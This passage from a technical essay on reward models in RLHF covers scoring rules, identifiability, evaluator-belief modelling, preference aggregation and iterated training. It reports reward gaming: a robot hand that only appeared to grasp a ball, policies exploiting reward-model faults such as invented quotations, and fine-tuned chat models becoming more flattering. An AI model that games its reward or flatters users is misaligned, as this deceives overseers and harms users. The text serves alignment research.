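Weighting some statements more heavily doesn't help either. Oddie proves that the conflict arises for a wide class of bounded proper scores that add up weighted penalties. All of these scores penalize a 50% forecast less than half as much as a complete mistake, so two such forecasts get a smaller total penalty than one complete mistake. Unbounded scores have a different problem. Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a model that is certain of a wrong ranking, whether the ranking has one pair in the wrong order or all three.

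Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that Proximity is false, because Anna has committed herself completely to one particular falsehood and it is reasonable to count that against her. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, also considers the principle too strong. It makes accuracy depend only on how much belief goes to the truth and how close the rest is to it. But one can value closeness and also value spreading belief evenly over the wrong possibilities.

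Schoenfield proposes a weaker condition. If two people differ only in that one gives more belief to a closer possibility and the other gives it to a more distant one, the first should get the lower penalty. The more distant possibility must contain all the errors of the closer one and at least one more. For example, suppose the weather turns out hot and rainy. One forecaster gave 30% to "hot and rainy", 50% to "hot and dry", and 10% to each of the other two possibilities. Another swapped the numbers for "hot and dry" and "cold and dry". The Brier penalties for "hot" and "rainy" add up to 0.40 for the first forecaster and 0.72 for the second, so the condition is met. Schoenfield proves that a version of the Brier score always meets it when distance is the number of errors.

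In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) blocks Oddie's proof differently, by scoring only mutually exclusive possibilities and setting the weights after the truth is known. This method may work for judging a forecast afterwards, but it can't be used while the truth is hidden. Oddie also notes that a score whose weights depend on the truth may no longer be proper.

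Schoenfield's reply seems the strongest. In any case, developers don't need one number for both purposes, because they can test their probabilities with a proper score and then use those probabilities to calculate expected distances.

### What comparisons leave open

Some differences between reward functions can't be detected from comparison data. For example, adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy ordering. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined, however many people judge each pair. These constants don't matter for training, but they matter if a developer compares raw scores across prompts, such as to find the questions that a chatbot answers worst. A score of 3 for medical advice and 5 for a poem, for instance, doesn't show that the poem is the better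 answer.

The comparisons also have to connect all the answers to each prompt. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the data don't show how A and B compare with C and D. A network can estimate this only by generalising from other prompts.

The sizes of the gaps between scores are harder to learn than the order. In an earlier example, three answers had true scores of 0, 1 and 10, and Model C scored them 0, 9 and 10. If people always choose the better answer, their choices fit both sets of scores equally well, however much data is collected. If people sometimes choose the worse answer, how often they do so shows how large the gap is, but only if the model of how people choose is right. For example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27% of people would choose the useless answer over the slightly better one under the true scores, but only about one in 8,000 would do so under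 Model C's scores.

### When the model of choice is wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour rather than from comparisons. One standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the action's long-term value if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. For a single choice between two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference multiplied by β.

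Their analysis assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from ambiguity in the behaviour or a wrong model of how the person chooses. Under the standard models, they find that the ambiguity is harmless if developers use the reward in the environment where they learned it, but that it may cause errors in a new one. For example, Model C ranks the best answer highest, so a policy that optimises it picks that answer when it can choose freely among the three. Suppose a new environment offers only the slightly better answer or a gamble with a 90% chance of the excellent answer and a 10% chance of the useless one. Model C assigns both options a value of 9, although their true values are 1 and 9.

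The standard models are robust to some wrong assumptions about choice but highly sensitive to others. According to Skalse and Abate, even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone is indifferent between 1 point now and a larger reward 100 steps later. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, the later reward must be worth about 2.7 points. A learner who assumes a factor of 0.95 would infer that it is worth about 169. A slightly wrong model of how actions affect the environment can cause similar errors.

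Discounting doesn't affect comparisons between two complete answers, but people's choices can depart from the Bradley-Terry model in other ways. If every judge is twice as reliable as the model assumes, all the learned gaps double, which leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Reliability that varies by subject is a worse problem. Suppose a sound proof is worth 2 points more than a subtly flawed one, but judges find the flaw hard to spot (β = 0.25). A poem that rhymes is worth 1 point more than one that doesn't, and judges notice the difference easily (β = 2). Judges then choose the sound proof 62% of the time and the rhyming poem 88% of the time, and the fitted gaps are 0.5 and 2. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, but rewards a policy four times as much for the rhyme as for the sound proof.

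Bias can reverse the order of two answers too. Suppose a careful answer is better than a confident one by 0.5 points, but judges choose as if confidence were worth an extra point. They pick the confident answer 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 points higher. More labels would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Testing the model on new labels from the same judges wouldn't reveal the error either, since the model correctly predicts how often they pick each answer.

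Skalse and Abate cite theoretical results by Armstrong and Mindermann that show why it is difficult to learn the model of choice from the same data as the reward. A person who always picks the answer with the highest reward makes the same choices as someone with exactly opposite values who always picks the answer they value least. To rule out the second explanation, we need information about human error that doesn't come from the choices themselves.

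### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using what evaluators believe an AI system has done to interpret their feedback. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged it from video. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed this, we can count the approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

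Their mathematical model describes each behaviour by a list of features. Let λ be the features the behaviour actually has, ε the features the evaluator believes it has, and w the value the evaluator places on each feature. Then

true value = λ · w, and feedback = ε · w,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. If we know λ and ε for each behaviour, we can try to solve for w.

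In one example, an evaluator judges code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1) and its believed features are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, the feedback can't be used to infer how bad vulnerabilities are. Any value for that feature would fit the feedback, even a positive one that rewards vulnerabilities.

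Another piece of code with the same true features can resolve this if the evaluator notices its vulnerability. Suppose the evaluator values validity at 1 and a vulnerability at −10. The code with the unnoticed vulnerability scores 1 and the other scores −9. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs can attribute the difference to the vulnerability and infer the correct value, −10. If the learner instead treats both vulnerabilities as noticed, it has two different scores for the same features, and a least-squares fit would value the vulnerability at −5.

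Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's true feature list is a weighted sum of the feature lists that evaluators believe the behaviours they see have. The weights can be negative. Evaluators can therefore misjudge some behaviours, as long as their beliefs cover enough combinations of features. When nothing is known about w beforehand, this condition is also necessary. Prior knowledge can replace some of the data, for example if we know that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

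The results are theoretical, and the main analysis assumes that evaluators give exact numerical scores. In practice, it is hard to know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of these beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

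A mistaken model of the evaluator's beliefs would be another wrong model of how they choose. If the evaluator noticed the vulnerability and didn't mind it, a learner that assumed they had missed it would wrongly attribute their approval to the oversight. Modelling beliefs also helps only if beliefs are easier to find out than values. Lang and Forré give an extreme case in which the only feature is "goodness", so specifying how much of it each behaviour has would require already knowing the evaluator's values.

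### Gold reward models as stand-ins

Researchers can replace human judgments with a gold reward model, a learned model whose scores are treated as the true preferences. They can query it as often as they like and use any metric to measure how far another reward model is from it. How well that distance estimates the distance to human preferences depends on how close the gold model is to those preferences.

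Suppose a gold model orders 25% of pairs differently from people, and a proxy orders 5% differently from the gold model. The proxy then differs from people on between 20% and 30% of pairs. A second proxy might differ from the gold model on 20% of pairs, four times as many as the first. If every one of those differences corrects a mistake of the gold model, the second proxy differs from people on only 5% of pairs. The proxy closer to the gold model is certain to be closer to people only if the two proxies' rates of disagreement with the gold model differ by more than twice the gold model's rate of disagreement with people, which here means more than 50 percentage points.

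Real proxies are unlikely to correct a gold model's mistakes so neatly, and may well share them. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues compared agreed with each other more than with people. If one of them had been the gold standard, the others would have looked much closer to human preferences than they were.

The gold model can also become less reliable during an experiment. As a policy optimises a proxy, its answers become less like those used to train the gold model to predict people's choices. A falling gold score may then mean that the answers have become worse or that the gold model is scoring them wrongly. If the score keeps rising, the policy may be exploiting a fault that the gold model shares with the proxy.

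Gold models are more useful for testing methods than for measuring closeness to people. Researchers can give simulated judges a known bias, or hide part of the behaviour from them, and check whether a method recovers the gold ranking. A method that fails when the target and the type of error are both known is unlikely to work with people. Success is weaker evidence, because real judges may make errors that nobody thought to simulate.

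Using several gold models built on different language models would reduce dependence on any one of them. Researchers could treat each gold model as a possible version of the true preferences, weight it by how well it predicts careful human judgements, and calculate a proxy's expected distance from the true preferences. This average would still miss any error that all the gold models share.

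## What is the target when people disagree or change their minds?

Averaging over possible rankings handles uncertainty about which ranking is the true one. But when people disagree, there may be no single true ranking, even if the developer knows exactly what everyone prefers. In that case, a reward model's distance to "human preferences" is undefined until someone decides whose preferences count, at what time, and how to combine them.

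### A cycle of three groups

Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers:

- The first group ranks them a > b > c.
- The second group ranks them b > c > a.
- The third group ranks them c > a > b.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two thirds of people might prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot match all three majorities, because scores cannot form a cycle.

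The rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b each match two majorities, so they tie as the closest, with a Kendall distance of 1. The other three rankings match only one majority. The average distance to the groups' own rankings doesn't break the tie, because it is 1.33 for each of these three and 1.67 for the others.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's choices would give the three answers equal scores. It would predict an even split on every pair, although the real split is 67 to 33. Training a policy on these scores with a drift penalty would not change the three answers' relative probabilities.

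If three annotators each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each annotator's ranking is partly random. Cycles are probably less common in practice, because real annotators mostly agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one. A cycle among poor answers would also hardly matter.

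### The voting rule hidden in the training loss

Training one reward model on many people's comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule to their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

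Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, the model's average predicted win rate for an answer y equals the actual one:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z),

where both averages are over the alternatives z. The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

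The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. If 60% of people rank three answers a > b > c and 40% rank them b > c > a, a majority prefers a to each of the other answers, but b has the highest Borda count.

| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Borda count | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0 |
| b | 40% and 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| c | 40% and 0% | 20% | −1.24 |

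A majority prefers a to each of the other answers, but the reward model scores b highest. It predicts that 58% of people prefer b to a, but only 40% do. Ranking b first may still be a reasonable compromise, since b is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people like a least.

Small decisions about the data can change the winner. If the developers leave out c, a wins. It also wins if they add three paraphrases of it, with a Borda count of 54% against 52% for b. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. But the correction depends on how developers measure similarity between answers, which is another form of framework dependence.

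Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so answer a would come first.

People can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If a's supporters, who make up 60%, pretended to prefer c to b, the Borda counts would be 60% for a, 50% for c and 40% for b, so a would win.

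### How much value can comparisons miss?

A developer might want the answer with the highest average value to people instead of the one with the most votes, but comparisons don't always show which answer that is. In the example above, suppose the minority values b at 1 and a at 0, and the majority values a at 1. If the majority values b at 0.9, the average value is 0.94 for b and 0.60 for a. If the majority values b at only 0.1, the average for b falls to 0.46. The answer with the higher average changes from b to a, although everyone ranks the two answers the same way in both cases.

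Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are. They also find that pooled training normally gets the order right when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer.

Training on pooled preferences can fail when an answer matters greatly to a few people. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave this information out, which slightly benefits most users but badly harms those who need the grant.

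In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average value an alignment method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which β multiplies the difference in value.

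Suppose β is 5. Answer y is worth 1 to one person in ten and nothing to everyone else. Answer x is worth 0.05 to everyone else and nothing to that one person. About 50.7% of choices then favour x, although y has more than twice the average value, 0.1 against 0.045. The one person's strong preference for y doesn't outweigh the others' weak preferences for x, because that person can choose y at most 100% of the time.

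Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for large β. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, even without a limit on how far the policy may drift. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with β, or be unbounded if developers choose the two answers in a pair together rather than independently. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how often real populations come close to them.

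With only one comparison per person, we can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Asking each person more questions can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

### Predicting pairs without scores

A model that judges two answers together can represent the cycle exactly by predicting 67% for each of the three majorities. Its distance from the population, measured as the average error in predicted shares, would then be zero, compared with 17 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry model with equal scores.

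Such a model doesn't determine which answer a policy should give. Nash learning from human feedback solves this by treating training as a game between two policies, where the goal is to produce the answer people prefer. The method looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the three-group cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave answer a would lose to one that always gave answer c.

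Liu and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, Nash learning mixes several answers only if no answer beats all the others by majority. In the 60-40 example, it would always give a, the answer that 40% of people like least, whereas the Borda count favours b. Nash learning does have the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about β/2, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this remains true when the policy must stay close to its starting point. However, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that adding a penalty can change which fairness conditions the method satisfies.

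### Do reward models predict how people divide?

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match the share of people who prefer each answer. They took 25 pairs of answers from each of six data sets and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They compared the average estimates with the predictions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

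| Type of prompt | Pairs | Correlation with estimated shares | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 points |

Correlations tend to be lower when the true shares vary less, but the larger average error suggests that the model really was worse at predicting opinions on open questions. The correlation was similar whether or not the two answers were paraphrases of each other. The targets were three people's guesses about others, not votes, so they may contain shared misconceptions.

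Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the model with a margin m in the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if opinion is evenly split, so training pushes scores further apart on pairs that people agree about. The training data had no repeated human judgements, so a language model generated ten artificial ones per pair. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, but with only 106 pairs the increase could be due to chance. The method also assumes that a language model can imitate human disagreement, and the paper acknowledges that support for this assumption is mixed.

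*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, tests predictions for individual users instead. It has 2,830 questions on art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, though those that avoided the criteria scored somewhat lower. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5.

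The best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When it also saw the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so most of the difficulty is in working out what a user wants. Simply adding the user's earlier questions to the reward models' input made them less accurate. The benchmark doesn't test whether users would choose as the criteria predict, because the users never compared the two answers.

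The paper calls benchmark accuracy a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. To test this, the researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy with PPO. Another language model judged the results by the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personal benchmarks, but they are still low, and with six models they could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best results in both tests.

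### Preferences that depend on when and how one asks

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they reward. Its 1,500 participants first described their preferences in a survey, then talked to language models and rated the models' answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

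In the survey, participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 on average and the importance of values at 54. When they later explained why they had chosen a particular answer, the averages were 79 and 67. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't cover, predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities it did cover.

Participants who cared more about a quality did favour models that other people considered strong in it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of that quality. The mismatch may therefore come partly from the measures, and it doesn't show that people misreport their priorities. The results also don't show that anyone's preferences changed, because a question about AI in general differs from a question about one answer.

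Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back for *PRISM-X*. The participants talked to a standard model and to models adapted in different ways, including two fine-tuned on the original PRISM ratings, without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned models, which suggests that their old ratings still contained useful information. But fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short conversations, but that the traits may be harmful in the long run. A reward model could therefore match people's immediate choices more closely while moving away from what they would want on reflection.

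Using a model may also change what people prefer. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, call this the reflexivity problem. For example, earlier answers may anchor how people judge later ones. They argue such effects are plausible but don't measure them. If users came to prefer long answers because a reward model favoured them, the model's accuracy would rise even though its scores had not changed. Anyone measuring closeness then has to decide whether to use preferences from before or after the change.

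### Combining preferences, separating them or using principles

One response is to choose the voting rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues argue that social choice theory makes the value judgements in such rules explicit. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), for example, constrains simple reward models to guarantee chosen fairness conditions, such as ranking one answer above another if everyone prefers it.

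Developers can also look for disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores, using hh-rlhf, a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When answers were compared by the low end of their score distributions, the harmful answer came out ahead 13% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower than the standard model's.

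The main objection to better aggregation is that no aggregation rule is neutral. Arrow's theorem shows that even a few modest fairness conditions can conflict, so developers must decide which to give up. This is a reason to state the rule openly, since training on pooled preferences already applies one.

Training separate models for different people or groups avoids some of these conflicts. In the three-group cycle, each group could have its own reward model that matches its preferences exactly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning compact personal reward models and combining them with an explicit voting rule when people need to make a shared decision.

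So far, the gains from personal data have been small. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a model adapted to each user did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole population improved them by 1.11 points. More data per person might increase the gains, since people seem to differ in stable ways and half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

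Rodemann and colleagues would rather align AI with stated principles than with observed preferences. They argue that people are better at agreeing on rational principles than at following them. For example, people who accept that preferences should not form cycles still make cyclic choices. Observed preferences also come from samples that may not represent the population. Collecting more data the same way doesn't remove this bias, while written principles can at least be inspected.

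Their own experiment gives this position limited support. It compared two ways of generating text from the same language model, one that scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety and one that scored higher on similarity to human writing. Human judges found the first more coherent in 66% of cases. This shows that imitating human writing is a poor way to produce text people like, but the experiment still relies on people's judgements to decide which text is better.

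Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system also results from combining people's views, and that someone has to decide what to do when its principles conflict. Requiring people's preferences to be consistent doesn't resolve the three-group cycle either, since everyone in it already has consistent preferences. Padmakumar and colleagues defend preference data on practical grounds, because people's choices are cheap to collect and training on them has worked well.

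Even when the principles agree, a reward model may not follow them. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter that compares answers. They prove that a reward model trained on these comparisons can score an answer above one that is both more helpful and less toxic. The same parameters determine all the scores, so fitting common or large differences may make the model get rarer or smaller ones wrong. This can happen even with reward models more flexible than linear ones, including small neural networks of any fixed width. For linear reward models, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem disappears in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Developers who train on principles therefore still have to choose their comparisons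 carefully.

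## Do reward models get closer to human preferences with each round of training?

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, teams that use RLHF in production keep updating both the preference data and the reward model. If each update corrected some errors and introduced none, reward models would move steadily towards human preferences, much as Popper hoped that science moves towards the truth through a series of false theories. Whether they do depends on which answers the new data cover and on how one compares the old and new models.

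### Why fresh data should help

In each round of iterated RLHF, developers sample pairs of answers from the latest policy and ask people to compare them. They train a new reward model on these comparisons, usually together with older ones, then optimise a policy against it and sample the next round's pairs from that policy.

The earlier example of a rare fault shows why this should work. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation that the reward model overrates, only about two of 1,000 pairs from the starting policy contain one faulty and one sound answer, which is too few to teach the reward model much. If optimisation raises the share of faulty answers to 63%, about 466 of the next 1,000 pairs will be mixed in this way. Retraining should then correct the error, provided annotators notice the invented quotations.

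The correction fails if optimisation goes too far. Once every answer contains an invented quotation, no new pair compares an answer that has one with an answer that doesn't, so the new labels provide no information about this fault.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early use of the method. Its reward models had become less reliable at high scores, probably because the data contained few answers that good. To keep the new answers varied, the researchers collected them from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle about once a week. For its Llama 2 models, Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

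More rounds also mean more data, so quantity alone could explain an improvement. The Anthropic researchers tested this with two data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models. The other drew equally on early models, rejection sampling, and policies from earlier rounds of RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the source of the answers mattered as well as their number.

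Collecting new human labels in every round is slow and expensive, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, reused old labels instead. They paused training, searched an existing data set for comparisons whose answers resembled the policy's current ones, and tuned the reward model on 2,000 of them. The policies from four ways of selecting comparisons competed against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 comparisons. They won 36% to 40% of the time after one round and 41% to 55% after two. The test covered only a small GPT-2 model, with another language model as the judge.

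### Four rounds with a known target

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a gold reward model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint, and optimised a policy against it with PPO. They used eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four.

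They varied three parts of the loop:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | the latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, with the total kept constant |
| Reward that the policy optimises | the latest reward model; the average or the lowest score from all reward models so far; a single model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting point of the policy | the original policy; the latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point |

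When the researchers pooled all comparisons and restarted from the original policy each time, the gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. The gold score at a given KL divergence also improved, but only slightly after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had learned from.

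Pooling worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of its advantage probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled data contained 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. No run used 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of fresh answers. But the other two options kept the amount of data constant and still did much better than the first round, so fresh answers seem to help on their own.

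Combining reward models worked less well than combining data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or parameters of successive reward models brought no clear gain over using the latest one. With 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score gave results that, by the fourth round, were close to those from combining data.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original policy, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers during long training. Blending the two policies led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

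### What the maximum mean discrepancy can detect

Average scores can hide errors on the few answers that score highest, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores. They first rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

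MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(p, g)].

Here p and p′ are two scores drawn at random from the learned reward model, and g and g′ are two from the gold model. The function k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. If the learned scores cluster where gold scores are rare, the last average is smaller and the discrepancy grows.

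In every round, the discrepancy between the learned and gold scores fell at first, then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. It rose fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore brought the learned scores closer to the gold scores near the new data, but the discrepancy still increased at greater distances from that data.

A small discrepancy is weak evidence of closeness, because the formula ignores which answer receives which score. Suppose the gold model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a reward model scores them 3, 2 and 1. The MMD is zero because the two distributions are the same, even though the reward model orders every pair wrongly. The measure can also be too strict, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes the distribution but not how policies are ranked. MMD therefore has neither of the two properties that Skalse and colleagues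 proved for STARC distances. In the final round, reward models trained only on the latest comparisons had consistently low discrepancies, but pooling comparisons across rounds led to better gold scores.

### Four successive models and human labels

All of these results measure closeness to a gold model, which has its own errors. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared successive reward models with human labels. These reward models help train Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and each time a new batch of choices arrived, Meta trained a new reward model on all the data so far. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of four models from late 2024 on comparisons from past conversations.

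| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

No update brought the model closer to human preferences by the containment standard, which allows no new errors. The October model scored lower than the September model on the September batch, so it must have got some pairs wrong that the September model got right. The December model likewise scored lower than the November model on the October batch. The November model scored higher than the October model on every batch in the table, but on a separate set of comparisons, from live chats between annotators and characters, its accuracy was lower on the October batch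 (62.4% against 64.4%).

On a fixed measure, the later models come closer to human preferences. Accuracy rose with every update, from 65.2% to 74.6% on all the data and from 57.3% to 65.0% on the live chats. This test favours the later models because it includes kinds of comparisons that only they had trained on. On the September batch alone, three months of additional data raised accuracy by just 1.7 points. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), an earlier study with human ratings, also found a small gain of about one point between its first and second reward models.

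Each of the first three models did badly on the batch that followed its training data, with accuracies of 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%. The December model's 74.2% accuracy on its own batch is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do on the next policy's replies.

### Why successive models need a common test

Testing each reward model only on its newest batch of comparisons can hide improvement, because the test changes each round and better policies can make it harder. Meta's models would have scored 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2% this way, suggesting almost no improvement over three months. Anthropic's last reward model in the 2022 experiments scored 74% on comparisons between early models' answers, 70% on answers chosen by rejection sampling, and 67% on answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. All three scores are for the same model, so the decline reflects the difficulty of the comparisons,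 since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Noisy labels can still hide progress on a common test. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs on which three annotators agreed and compared it with a version without this training. Both scored 59.0% when each test pair had one annotator's label, picked at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the trained model scored 70.9% and the other 66.8%.

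The test should contain answers from every round, because a reward model can improve on new answers while getting worse on old ones. Suppose an early reward model has learned to penalise insults but overrates invented quotations. The policy stops insulting people and starts inventing quotations, so the next round's comparisons contain many invented quotations and no insults. A reward model trained only on those comparisons learns to penalise invented quotations but learns nothing about insults, so the next policy might return to them. Training on comparisons from every round avoids this because the earlier ones include insults.

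*FLoRA* (2025) calls an extreme form of this problem "catastrophic reward forgetting". A robot had learned to close a drawer, and the researchers then tuned its reward model on a few preferences about how to do it. The tuned reward model gave high rewards in only a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid one side of the drawer.

Forgetting is usually milder. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for AI-generated images because the previous version had learned mostly from older image generators. To try to prevent forgetting, the researchers checked every training step against old comparisons. If a step would have made the model fit those comparisons worse, they removed the part of the step responsible. Training on new human labels raised accuracy on new images from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. Accuracy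 on the main older data set still fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

A second stage of training, which also used images without human labels, raised that last figure to 86.7%. But the finished model scored 66.0% and 70.5% on two earlier benchmarks, slightly below its published predecessor's 66.8% and 72.2%. So which model is closer to human preferences depends on how much weight the older images get. A developer who uses only recent generators has little reason to care about the drop. It would matter more to someone who restarts training from an old policy in each round, because the reward model must judge that policy's answers again.

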